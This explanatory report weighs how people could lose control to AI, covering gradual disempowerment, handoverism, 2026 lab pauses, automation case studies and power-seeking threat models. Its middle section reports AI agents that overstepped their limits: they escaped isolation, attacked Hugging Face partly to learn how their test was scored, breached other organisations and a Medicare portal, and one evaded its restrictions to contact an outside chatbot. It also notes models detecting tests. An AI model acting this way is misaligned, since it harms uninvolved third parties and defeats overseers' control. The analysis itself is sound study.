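A single firm can choose to pay for more reviewers, but its competitors may make that expensive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future through many separate decisions of this kind, without any machine seizing power. The argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees this.
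2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because all three depend on human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where an economy or a state already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads from one to another. Companies that grow rich by replacing workers, for example, can spend the money on changing the laws that protect workers.
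6. If all of them drift away from human interests together, people end up unable to command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Kulveit and colleagues note that about 60% of American national income has long gone to workers, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Shops stock what ordinary people want because those people have money, and most of them have it because an employer needs their work. Governments have also needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave governments a reason to educate people and listen to them.

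Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to delegate, because those that insist on close human oversight will lose business to those that don't. An invented example shows how this can leave every firm worse off. Each of 1,000 firms can gain €10,000 by handing a job to AI. Each handover also does €15,000 of harm, say by reducing what customers can afford, and the harm falls equally on all 1,000 firms. A firm bears only €15 of the harm it causes, so it gains €9,985 by delegating, whatever the others do. But if all of them delegate, each gains €10,000 and loses €15,000, which leaves it €5,000 worse off. A firm that held back alone would lose even more.

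If each handover caused €5,000 of harm, the same decisions would make every firm richer. The argument therefore depends on the size of the harm, which Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect will be large but do not measure.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies expect to give way to this pressure. Kokotajlo once polled an audience of about 100 people by show of hands, some 40% of whom worked at leading AI companies. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that they typically guessed a company would be about three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automated its own AI research, and would give up a third of that lead, or about one month, to proceed more safely. A company might not do what the audience predicted.

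Retired people are a possible counterexample to step 2. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies treat them rather well, largely because they vote. Perhaps votes would protect everyone else too. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these governments still need workers, who expect to grow old, and police officers, who would have to enforce any decision to take the vote away. No state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its citizens, so history can't show whether votes would protect people in a state that could.

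Another objection, made in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts like this one assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. People losing their incomes might, for example, elect a government that stopped the building of data centres. They would also have less to spend on the products whose sales fund new chips. Such a disruption could halt the process partway, though it would probably be unpleasant too.

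### Narayanan and Kapoor's reply

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) makes the best-known case for staying calm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but never became independent actors. They distinguish a system's abilities from its power to affect the world, and argue that people can keep controlling that power however far the abilities advance. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

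They also think there will be time to learn how. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model, and companies turn it into products, such as a code editor. Individuals then start using them, and finally organisations change how they work. The later stages can take decades. Factories needed about forty years to get most of the benefit from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers.

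People who want control also have options besides watching every decision. A summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers, formal verification, and giving each system only the access it needs. Several of these work at machine speed, so they address Wiener's concern better than a human reviewer could.

Competition doesn't always reward carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor give the good example of self-driving cars. Uber gave up developing its own after a test car killed a woman in 2018. Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later stopped funding its robotaxis. Waymo, which had been more cautious, became the market leader. But competition may not punish a slow decline in how much of a company's software its engineers understand, because that decline isn't visible like a car crash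 and nobody is clearly to blame for it.

Their later work mostly extends the thesis. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, on their own site, says the core of the thesis is a way of understanding cause and effect between AI and society, not any particular prediction about AI's impact. They call this a very weak claim. They also reject the possibility of a sudden takeoff, and so see no need to imagine the world much further ahead. In 2026 they co-wrote a paper which proposes that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An agent that gets a different ten invoices wrong every day is as accurate as one that always fails on the same ten, but its errors are much harder to guard against. As long as agents remain unreliable in this way, cautious firms have a reason to hold back from delegating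 to them.

Slow adoption is a reason to doubt a sudden takeover, but Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual one. If each year's delegation is hard to reverse, spreading it over forty years doesn't change where it leads, though it gives people more chances to notice and pass laws. In a related criticism, *AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the job market in 2035, but denies that slow effects would make AI an ordinary tool.

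The pace also varies widely. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90% in little more than a year, and AI review overtook human review within months. Software firms, unlike most hospitals and railways, can change how they work without a permit, a new building or a customer's agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale therefore fits regulated and physical work much better than programming, which is most of the work at companies that build AI.

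### Teslo's objection to a settled handover

Some of the people who build AI no longer think the outcome is open. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He said he didn't want this, but that "we cannot stop at this point", and he feared extinction more than being ruled.

People now call the idea handoverism. In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) credits the essayist Scott Alexander with separating it from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans even at their expense. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AI in control may serve them best. Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies, and a larger share of core staff inside them, hold some version of this view. She bases these figures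 on her impression rather than a survey.

Teslo objects that people still have some authority over how the technology develops, and that most of humanity has never agreed to give up that authority. She also asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. EconoTimes' *Ruxandra Teslo Warns Superintelligent AI Could Leave People Without Political Agency* (2026) reports her further argument that people who had surrendered oversight couldn't know whether the system still acted in their interests, and that later generations would have no chance to choose differently.

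The point about later generations seems the strongest, because it holds even if the AI is as good as its makers hope. If a country can't dismiss its AI administrator, its one decision to delegate rules out all later ones. Handoverists can answer that human rule also binds the future. According to an essay from Forethought, AI could lock in the moral beliefs of today's humans, and any handover should go to systems that keep questioning what is right. But that risk is a reason to keep decisions reversible, which a permanent handover doesn't do.

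In a lecture at Harvard, published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was speaking for himself, said that each decision to delegate can make sense on its own, but that together these decisions forfeit human authority over much of civilisation. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument. Ball rejects this outcome and detests the sense that it is inevitable, but he admits it is hard to describe how people would stay in charge alongside vastly superior machines.

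Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, denies wanting a handover. In a reply quoted in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), he calls turning over government to AI "a terrible idea" and says people confuse it with more prosaic delegation, such as letting AI drive a car or design a cancer drug. He has mixed views about that kind of delegation. In early November Anthropic said it didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive leading models without meaningful human supervision.

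Amodei's distinction works for any single task, such as driving a taxi, which people can hand to software without losing the right to govern themselves. Ball and Kulveit are concerned with the combined effect of many tasks. The distinction doesn't establish how many prosaic tasks people can hand over before officeholders depend on AI for everything they know and have little power beyond their formal authority.

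Teslo told a *New York Times* reporter that some people in San Francisco want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own. The 1,000 firms are in the same position. One company's freedom to refuse may therefore make little difference, and the effective choice belongs to governments or to companies acting together. This doesn't show that a handover is inevitable, because a rule that bound every firm would remove each firm's reason to go ahead.

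### Agents that went beyond their instructions

The challenges so far concern authority that people give away, but in 2026 agents also did things that nobody had authorised. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed an attack that had taken place between 11 and 13 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

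The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills. METR, which investigated the incident, counted about 1,200 agents in its report of 26 August. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. In September the American senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach.

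OpenAI had delegated a test and the computing power to run it. It had not given the agents permission to work together or to attack a real company. Hugging Face had delegated nothing. The agents' goal was quite ordinary. An agent can do this kind of damage without wanting power, if it has a task, a reason to go outside it and a way to do so. Wiener's delay was long in this case, because OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the attack had ended.

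The problem at Anthropic was more clearly one of access. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations in tests, going back to April, that staff had set up wrongly. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Staff had "let" these incidents happen only in the sense of making them possible, without deciding to permit them.

In June an AI agent had also exceeded its mandate and gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which covers nearly everyone who lives there. When an agent reaches a system like that, most of the people at risk never chose to delegate anything to it and had no say in what it may do.

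These incidents show that a company can know less about what its agents are doing than it would need to know for the reassurance to hold, though not that the agents were beyond anyone's control. They happened in tests, and tests of hacking skill are more likely than most work to produce this behaviour.

### The pauses of 2026

The companies' responses are the best evidence on the other side, because they gave up time and probably money.

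| Company and month | What it held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training aimed at releasing its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run | It started the large run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |
| Anthropic, August | Outside tests of hacking skill and some riskier training | The pause on riskier training lasted several weeks |
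| OpenAI, September | All other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | ARC Prize had results for GPT-6.2 Astra by November |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | A later version, GPT-6.2, followed |

OpenAI's September pause came after an agent in a training run got past its restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the company's report. The Associated Press linked the pause instead to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had further safeguards. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

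So companies can stop in the short run, despite claims that nobody can. Two leading companies paused parts of their work within weeks of discovering a problem, in the middle of a race. But the pauses didn't last. The September pause can't have continued in full into November, because outsiders had tested a newer Astra by then. This doesn't prove bad faith, since OpenAI may have added the safeguards it wanted. But outsiders have little way to judge, and OpenAI itself decided both to stop and when to start again.

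The length of the pauses fits the guess of Kokotajlo's audience rather well. A company with a lead of a few months can hold back for a few weeks, but neither company has shown what it would do if safety required a year. Shelving a release also restricts only customers, and staff can keep giving the model work unless the company pauses its own use too. The attack on Hugging Face began with agents that OpenAI was testing internally.

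## Outcomes under different combinations of ability and authority

OpenAI's agents needed real skill to break into Hugging Face, but much simpler software has caused far more disruption when people gave it enough authority. Some very able systems have done a lot of good with little authority, and a few have done well with full control of a narrow task.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, an American investment fund set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. The value of each contract depended on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by two American regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, explains that the fund left the selling to a program with one rule. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number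 of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took. It sold the 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. The fund's last sale this large, made partly by hand and partly with programs that considered price and time, had taken over five hours to reach 75,000 contracts.

The fund's program sold faster when trading was heavy, but the number of trades was a poor guide to how many people wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts it sold and soon began trading them with each other. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

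A simplified model shows how this can feed on itself. Let $B$ be the trading that would have happened anyway each minute, and $k$ the number of times each contract the program sells changes hands. Trading in the next minute is then

$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,k\,V_t$$

Trading settles at 1.8 times $B$ if $k$ is 5, and at ten times $B$ if $k$ is 10. If $k$ is above 11, trading grows until something else stops it.

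The price of the contracts fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes. Then the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, buyers came back, and prices began to recover. But many firms' trading systems had switched themselves off when prices fell, so some individual shares had almost no buyers. A few shares of well-known companies sold for a cent, and others for $100,000. The Dow Jones index dropped by nearly 1,000 points, which briefly wiped out $1 trillion, according to CNNMoney (2010). By the end of the day the main indices were down only about 3%.

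That evening the exchanges cancelled over 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 p.m. Many other trades at very low prices stood, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. An investor whose shares had sold for 65% below their 2:40 p.m. price therefore got them back, while one whose shares had sold for 55% below it did not.

Not everyone accepts that the fund's program was the main cause. The futures exchange replied that the fund's orders made up less than 9% of trading while it was selling. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. Whatever the main cause, the fund's program worked as designed. A *New York Times* account quoted in *Flash Crash report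 released* (2010) names the fund as Waddell & Reed and describes the program as a widely used one from Barclays, whose settings the fund had chosen. A better program would have taken the price into account, but so would the fund's earlier arrangement, which combined the technology of the time with some human judgement.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used an even simpler calculation. From 2015 the government looked for welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, describes the scheme's heavy reliance on income averaging. The government divided a person's annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

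Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and then loses her job. For the next 13 fortnights she has no income, correctly reports this, and receives a benefit that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. Her income for the year is A$26,000, or A$1,000 a fortnight on average. The scheme would calculate her debt as if she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight while on the benefit and not reported it, which comes to 13 times A$500, or A$6,500, though she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only when income is steady, and it isn't steady for people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year.

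The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, around A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 parliamentary report. It pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a figure of more than 500,000 victims, so the two totals probably cover different groups.

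People could contest a debt, but they had to show that the calculation was wrong, for instance with payslips from a job they had left years earlier. Some couldn't answer the letters at all because of disability, disadvantage or distress (Community Legal Centres Australia, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*). Others appealed, and tribunal members rejected income averaging in many cases. But each decision helped only the person who had appealed, and the government kept using the method for everyone else.

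The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful around the same time. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based on averaging, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023. The inquiry's head, Catherine Holmes, called averaging "patently unreliable" in her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces. She also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after the government pursued them for debts.

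A clerk with a calculator could have found the flaw in an afternoon, and many people inside and outside the government pointed it out. The scheme did so much harm because officials accepted the calculation as proof of a debt for four years.

### Breast screening in the MASAI trial

The software in Swedish breast screening is far more capable than either of those programs, but it can't recall a woman for further tests. The MASAI trial compared two ways of reading breast X-rays. In the usual method, two radiologists read every woman's images. In the other, AI first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist then read examinations with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists decided whom to recall in both groups. The trial assigned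 the 105,934 women to the groups at random, so the groups should have been very similar.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, brings together the trial's results.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that came to light before the next screening, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
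| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. If 10% of women get a score of 10, 100 women need 110 readings instead of 200, which is 45% fewer.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily save lives, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The second row of the table is the best available test of this. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 came to light before the next screening, a difference that could be due to chance. So most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have caused symptoms before then. Some would have become dangerous later and others never would, but the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so it can't show how many of each there were. It did show that the AI method missed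 no more cancers than the usual one, which was its aim.

The AI had more influence than "the radiologist decides" suggests. When it gave a low score, no second radiologist read the images, and nobody checked whether that was wise for each woman. Instead, the trial tested the whole arrangement, including any cases in which a wrong score misled a radiologist, before other hospitals adopted it. The results cover only the version of the software used in the trial. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening in a Norwegian study, up from 87.1%, but did no better on the cancers that appeared between screenings.

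### Waymo's cars

A self-driving car can't wait for anyone's approval before it steers or brakes. Waymo's cars have no human driver. Their software has complete authority over steering and braking, but only for one car at a time in a few cities, and the company can take the whole fleet off the road. Staff can also remotely give a car extra information when it meets an unusual situation.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the latest peer-reviewed comparison with people. It covers 56.7 million miles, and most of its authors work for Waymo. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 96% fewer at intersections, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running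 Out*. On its website, Waymo has since reported 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, based on 271 million miles driven up to June 2026.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, gives similar results. It had not yet been peer reviewed when it came out in July 2026. The researchers read 736 accounts of crashes involving self-driving cars and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. By city, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo's cars had driven too little for the result to mean much.

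These comparisons have several limits.

- They cover ordinary streets but not motorways.
- The human drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so the cars are safer than the average driver but not necessarily safer than a careful one.
- About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. This can't explain most of the gap, since Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.
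- They say little about deaths. Human drivers in these cities are involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles. Over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, that rate would give 1.1 fatal crashes, and there is a 33% chance of none at all. The absence of any in their data is therefore weak evidence.

Crash rates also leave out mistakes that don't cause crashes. In late 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin that had stopped to let children on or off. The company sent corrected software to all the affected cars in November, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and in December it formally recalled 3,067 cars. None of the cars had hit anyone. But Education Week (2026) reports that the violations continued after the recall, and that by late January the school district had documented 23 of them. The NTSB, the federal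 agency that investigates transport accidents, opened an investigation.

A human driver who ignores a school bus endangers children on one route, while a fault in shared software could lead every car that runs it to do the same. A correction, if it works, can also reach every car within days, much faster than human drivers could be retrained. The school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the roads when children were using the buses but couldn't order it to do so, and the parents had never chosen to use a driverless car.

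### When adding a person makes the result worse

In the MASAI trial of breast screening, people working with AI did better than people without it. The trial had no group in which AI decided by itself, so it didn't test whether people working with AI did better than AI would have done alone.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own. The result depended mostly on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds in pictures, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together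 90%. Combining the two also tended to reduce accuracy in decisions and to work better for creating things such as text, though few of the experiments tested creative tasks.

A person who has the last word helps only if she can tell when to use it. If the AI is right with probability $a$, she corrects a share $r$ of its wrong answers and she spoils a share $f$ of its right ones, together they are right with probability

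$$a(1-f) + (1-a)\,r$$

A person who can overrule an AI improves the result only if $(1-a)\,r$ is greater than $a f$, where $a$ is the share of answers the AI gets right, $r$ is the share of its wrong answers she corrects, and $f$ is the share of its right answers she spoils. If the AI is right 90% of the time and she spoils 5% of its right answers, she has to correct more than 45% of the wrong ones. If the AI is right 99% of the time and she spoils only 1% of its right answers, she has to correct more than 99% of the wrong ones. So as systems improve, people who overrule them on ordinary decisions become more likely to do harm.

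The experiments ended in 2023, before most people had used a language model at work, but newer evidence partly supports their results. In a randomized trial, doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference well within chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Sánchez searched the medical literature in the summer of 2026 and found no other randomized trial of open-ended diagnosis. In 2025, Goh and colleagues published a related trial with more encouraging results. They asked 92 doctors how they would treat patients, and those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

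The 92% result isn't a good reason to remove the doctor, because somebody had already examined these patients, decided which facts mattered and written them down. But it does suggest that doctors often failed to accept good advice, which is the opposite of the automation bias described earlier. People make both mistakes, and training them to be more distrustful would reduce automation bias but lead them to reject more good advice.

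Average accuracy also leaves out some reasons to involve people. A reviewer who slightly lowers it may still be worth having if she catches the one payment in 10,000 that would ruin the firm. She would do better to review only the large payments.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

A person can take over from a machine only if she can still do the work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied this at four Polish clinics. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics had introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done over 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the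 AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without AI in the three months after.

The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance. But the study had no comparison group of doctors assigned to work without AI, so something else that changed between the two periods could explain the fall. The patients were different people. The clinics also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first, and busier doctors may look less carefully. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients in the second period, less than they had found without it in the first. Randomized trials have usually found that AI raises detection, so this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

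Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have paid less attention without the markings they had become used to. That would harm patients just as much, but doctors could correct it much faster than a lost skill. Sánchez seems right to treat the study as a reason for further research rather than as proof.

Suppose that the loss is real, and that at a good clinic AI raises detection to 35%. Patients would then be better off on average as long as the AI was available in at least 48% of examinations:

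$$\frac{28.4 - 22.4}{35 - 22.4} \approx 0.48$$

This is easy to achieve for a reliable system. The loss of skill matters much more if the software fails everywhere at once or its owner withdraws it, because the clinics would then depend on a skill their doctors had stopped practising.

### What shaped the outcomes

The simplest systems did the most harm in these cases, while the much more capable systems in breast screening and driving had good results overall. Four circumstances explain much of this difference.

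| Case | Check before the result took effect | Ability to reverse it | Repetition of one error | Ability of those affected to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | None | Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades | Many programs reacted alike within minutes | Only afterwards |
| Robodebt | Possible, but officials relied on averaging | Money after years, distress never | About 433,000 people | Formal right, with little effect |
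| MASAI | A radiologist read every image | Further tests could clear a woman after a false alarm, but not undo a delay | All women in the AI group had the same software | Women could decline screening |
| Waymo | Testing before release, none on the road | Not for a serious crash | The whole fleet could share a fault | Passengers could refuse, but pedestrians could only complain |

A simple formula brings ability and three of these circumstances together. If a system makes $N$ decisions and gets a share $p$ of them wrong, people catch a share $c$ of the errors in time and later undo a share $u$ of the remaining harm, and each error would cost $L$, the expected harm is

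$$H = N\,p\,(1-c)(1-u)\,L$$

The system's ability appears only in $p$. Suppose a weak system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 10% wrong. A clerk catches 90% of the errors, and the firm can recover half the losses from the rest. At €1,000 an error, the expected harm is €5,000. A much better system gets only 1% wrong, but the firm lets it make 100,000 decisions that nobody checks or reverses. Its expected harm is €1 million, 200 times as much. It makes 100 times as many decisions, so its expected harm per decision is twice as high.

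Objections from the people affected can improve all the other terms, because they reveal errors that nobody inside the organisation noticed. They are especially valuable when a system repeats one error. If 1,000 clerks each made their own mistakes, a successful appeal against one clerk's decision would be little evidence about the work of the other 999. Under Robodebt, a single tribunal decision against averaging was good evidence that every debt based on averaging alone was unsound. Officials therefore had the information they needed to stop the scheme years before they stopped it.

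Using the same software in many firms also changes the kind of harm. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing access to their accounts through a software fault. If the faults are independent, about ten firms lose access each year, and the others can help them or take over their business. If all the firms use the same software and it fails for everyone at once, all 1,000 lose access together about once in 100 years. The average number of failures is the same, but a country can cope far more easily with the independent faults.

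Waymo's cars are the best evidence that ability still matters a great deal. Nobody checks their decisions on the road or can reverse a serious crash, but they injure fewer people than human drivers do. Letting them drive unchecked works because each decision affects a few people at most and crashes are common enough for researchers to measure. After tens of millions of miles, people can know fairly well how safe the cars are, but they can't learn in the same way whether a machine should control nuclear weapons.

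### A system that takes control

People who warn of an AI catastrophe often mean that a system could take power against people's wishes. To do this, the system would need great ability in several areas, an aim that power would help it achieve, and a route to power, such as access to money, computers, weapons or people who will act for it. People would also have to fail to stop it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by Yoshua Bengio, uses "loss of control" for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. To cause this, a system would have to be able to avoid oversight, carry out long plans and prevent people from intervening. The experts concluded that the systems of the time couldn't do these things well enough, although they were getting better at some of them, such as working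 independently. Models had also become more likely to recognise when they were being tested, which makes dangerous abilities harder to detect before release. The experts disagreed widely about how likely a loss of control is. The report came out in February, before the agent incidents of the summer, so its conclusion that systems weren't yet capable enough may already be out of date.

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) divides the argument into six steps and gives a probability for each, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

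| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans well and is powerful enough to matter | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do very great damage | 65% |
| This grows until people have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome is a catastrophe for humanity's future | 95% |

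The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to over 10%. The individual numbers are guesses, and halving three of them would bring the product below 1%. The table is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for the total.

Zador and LeCun doubt that a machine would have any aim that leads to domination. They argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that people want to dominate each other because they evolved as social animals, and that intelligence alone doesn't create this desire. They are right that a system can be good at something, such as chess, without wanting power. But power can still be useful to a system that doesn't want it for its own sake, because money, access and freedom from interruption help with almost any task.

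Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and power supports a better objection, at least for now. A machine that depends on human workers for its electricity is in a weak position to threaten them. This objection becomes weaker as people connect systems to more accounts and machines. It is also weaker against a very persuasive system, which could get people to do things it can't do itself.

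### Harm through authority that people give away

People could also cause a catastrophe by giving too much authority to a system that wants nothing and isn't particularly clever. Robodebt and the flash crash were small examples. In a larger one, the system would need authority over something that very many lives depend on, such as weapons, electricity or food supplies.

Suppose a missile-warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years on average. If officers recognise 99% of these as false, the chance that one leads to a launch within 50 years is about 5%. If a government connects the system directly to its missiles to respond faster, the chance rises to over 99%, even though the system's ability is the same and it has no hostile aim.

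Gradual disempowerment is a slower version in which no single decision does great harm. The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) distinguished "active" loss of control, in which systems undermine people's control, from "passive" loss, in which people stop exercising it.

Sceptics can say that societies usually correct mistakes of this kind. After the flash crash, American regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Australia ended Robodebt and cancelled the debts. Neither episode came close to a catastrophe, and people had built dangerous automatic systems long before modern AI. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the remedy is ordinary safety engineering and good government, which don't require theories about superintelligence.

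They are probably right about the remedy, but their confidence in correction depends on having time for it. The five-second pause in 2010 worked because the exchange had installed it beforehand, and Robodebt lasted four years even though its flaw was easy to understand. Correction is useless if the first mistake is irreversible, as a nuclear launch would be. Better AI could make this kind of harm more likely in one way, because people give more authority to systems that have worked well and get less practice at doing without them.

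The two kinds of catastrophe call for partly different precautions. Making a system's aims match its owner's would reduce the danger that it takes control, but the system could still raise a false alarm by mistake. Keeping people in charge of irreversible decisions helps with both, since a system that already controls the missiles doesn't have to seize them. But limits on authority depend on the security that enforces them, and a system that can break into other computers may get access that nobody gave it. These limits therefore become harder to enforce as ability grows.
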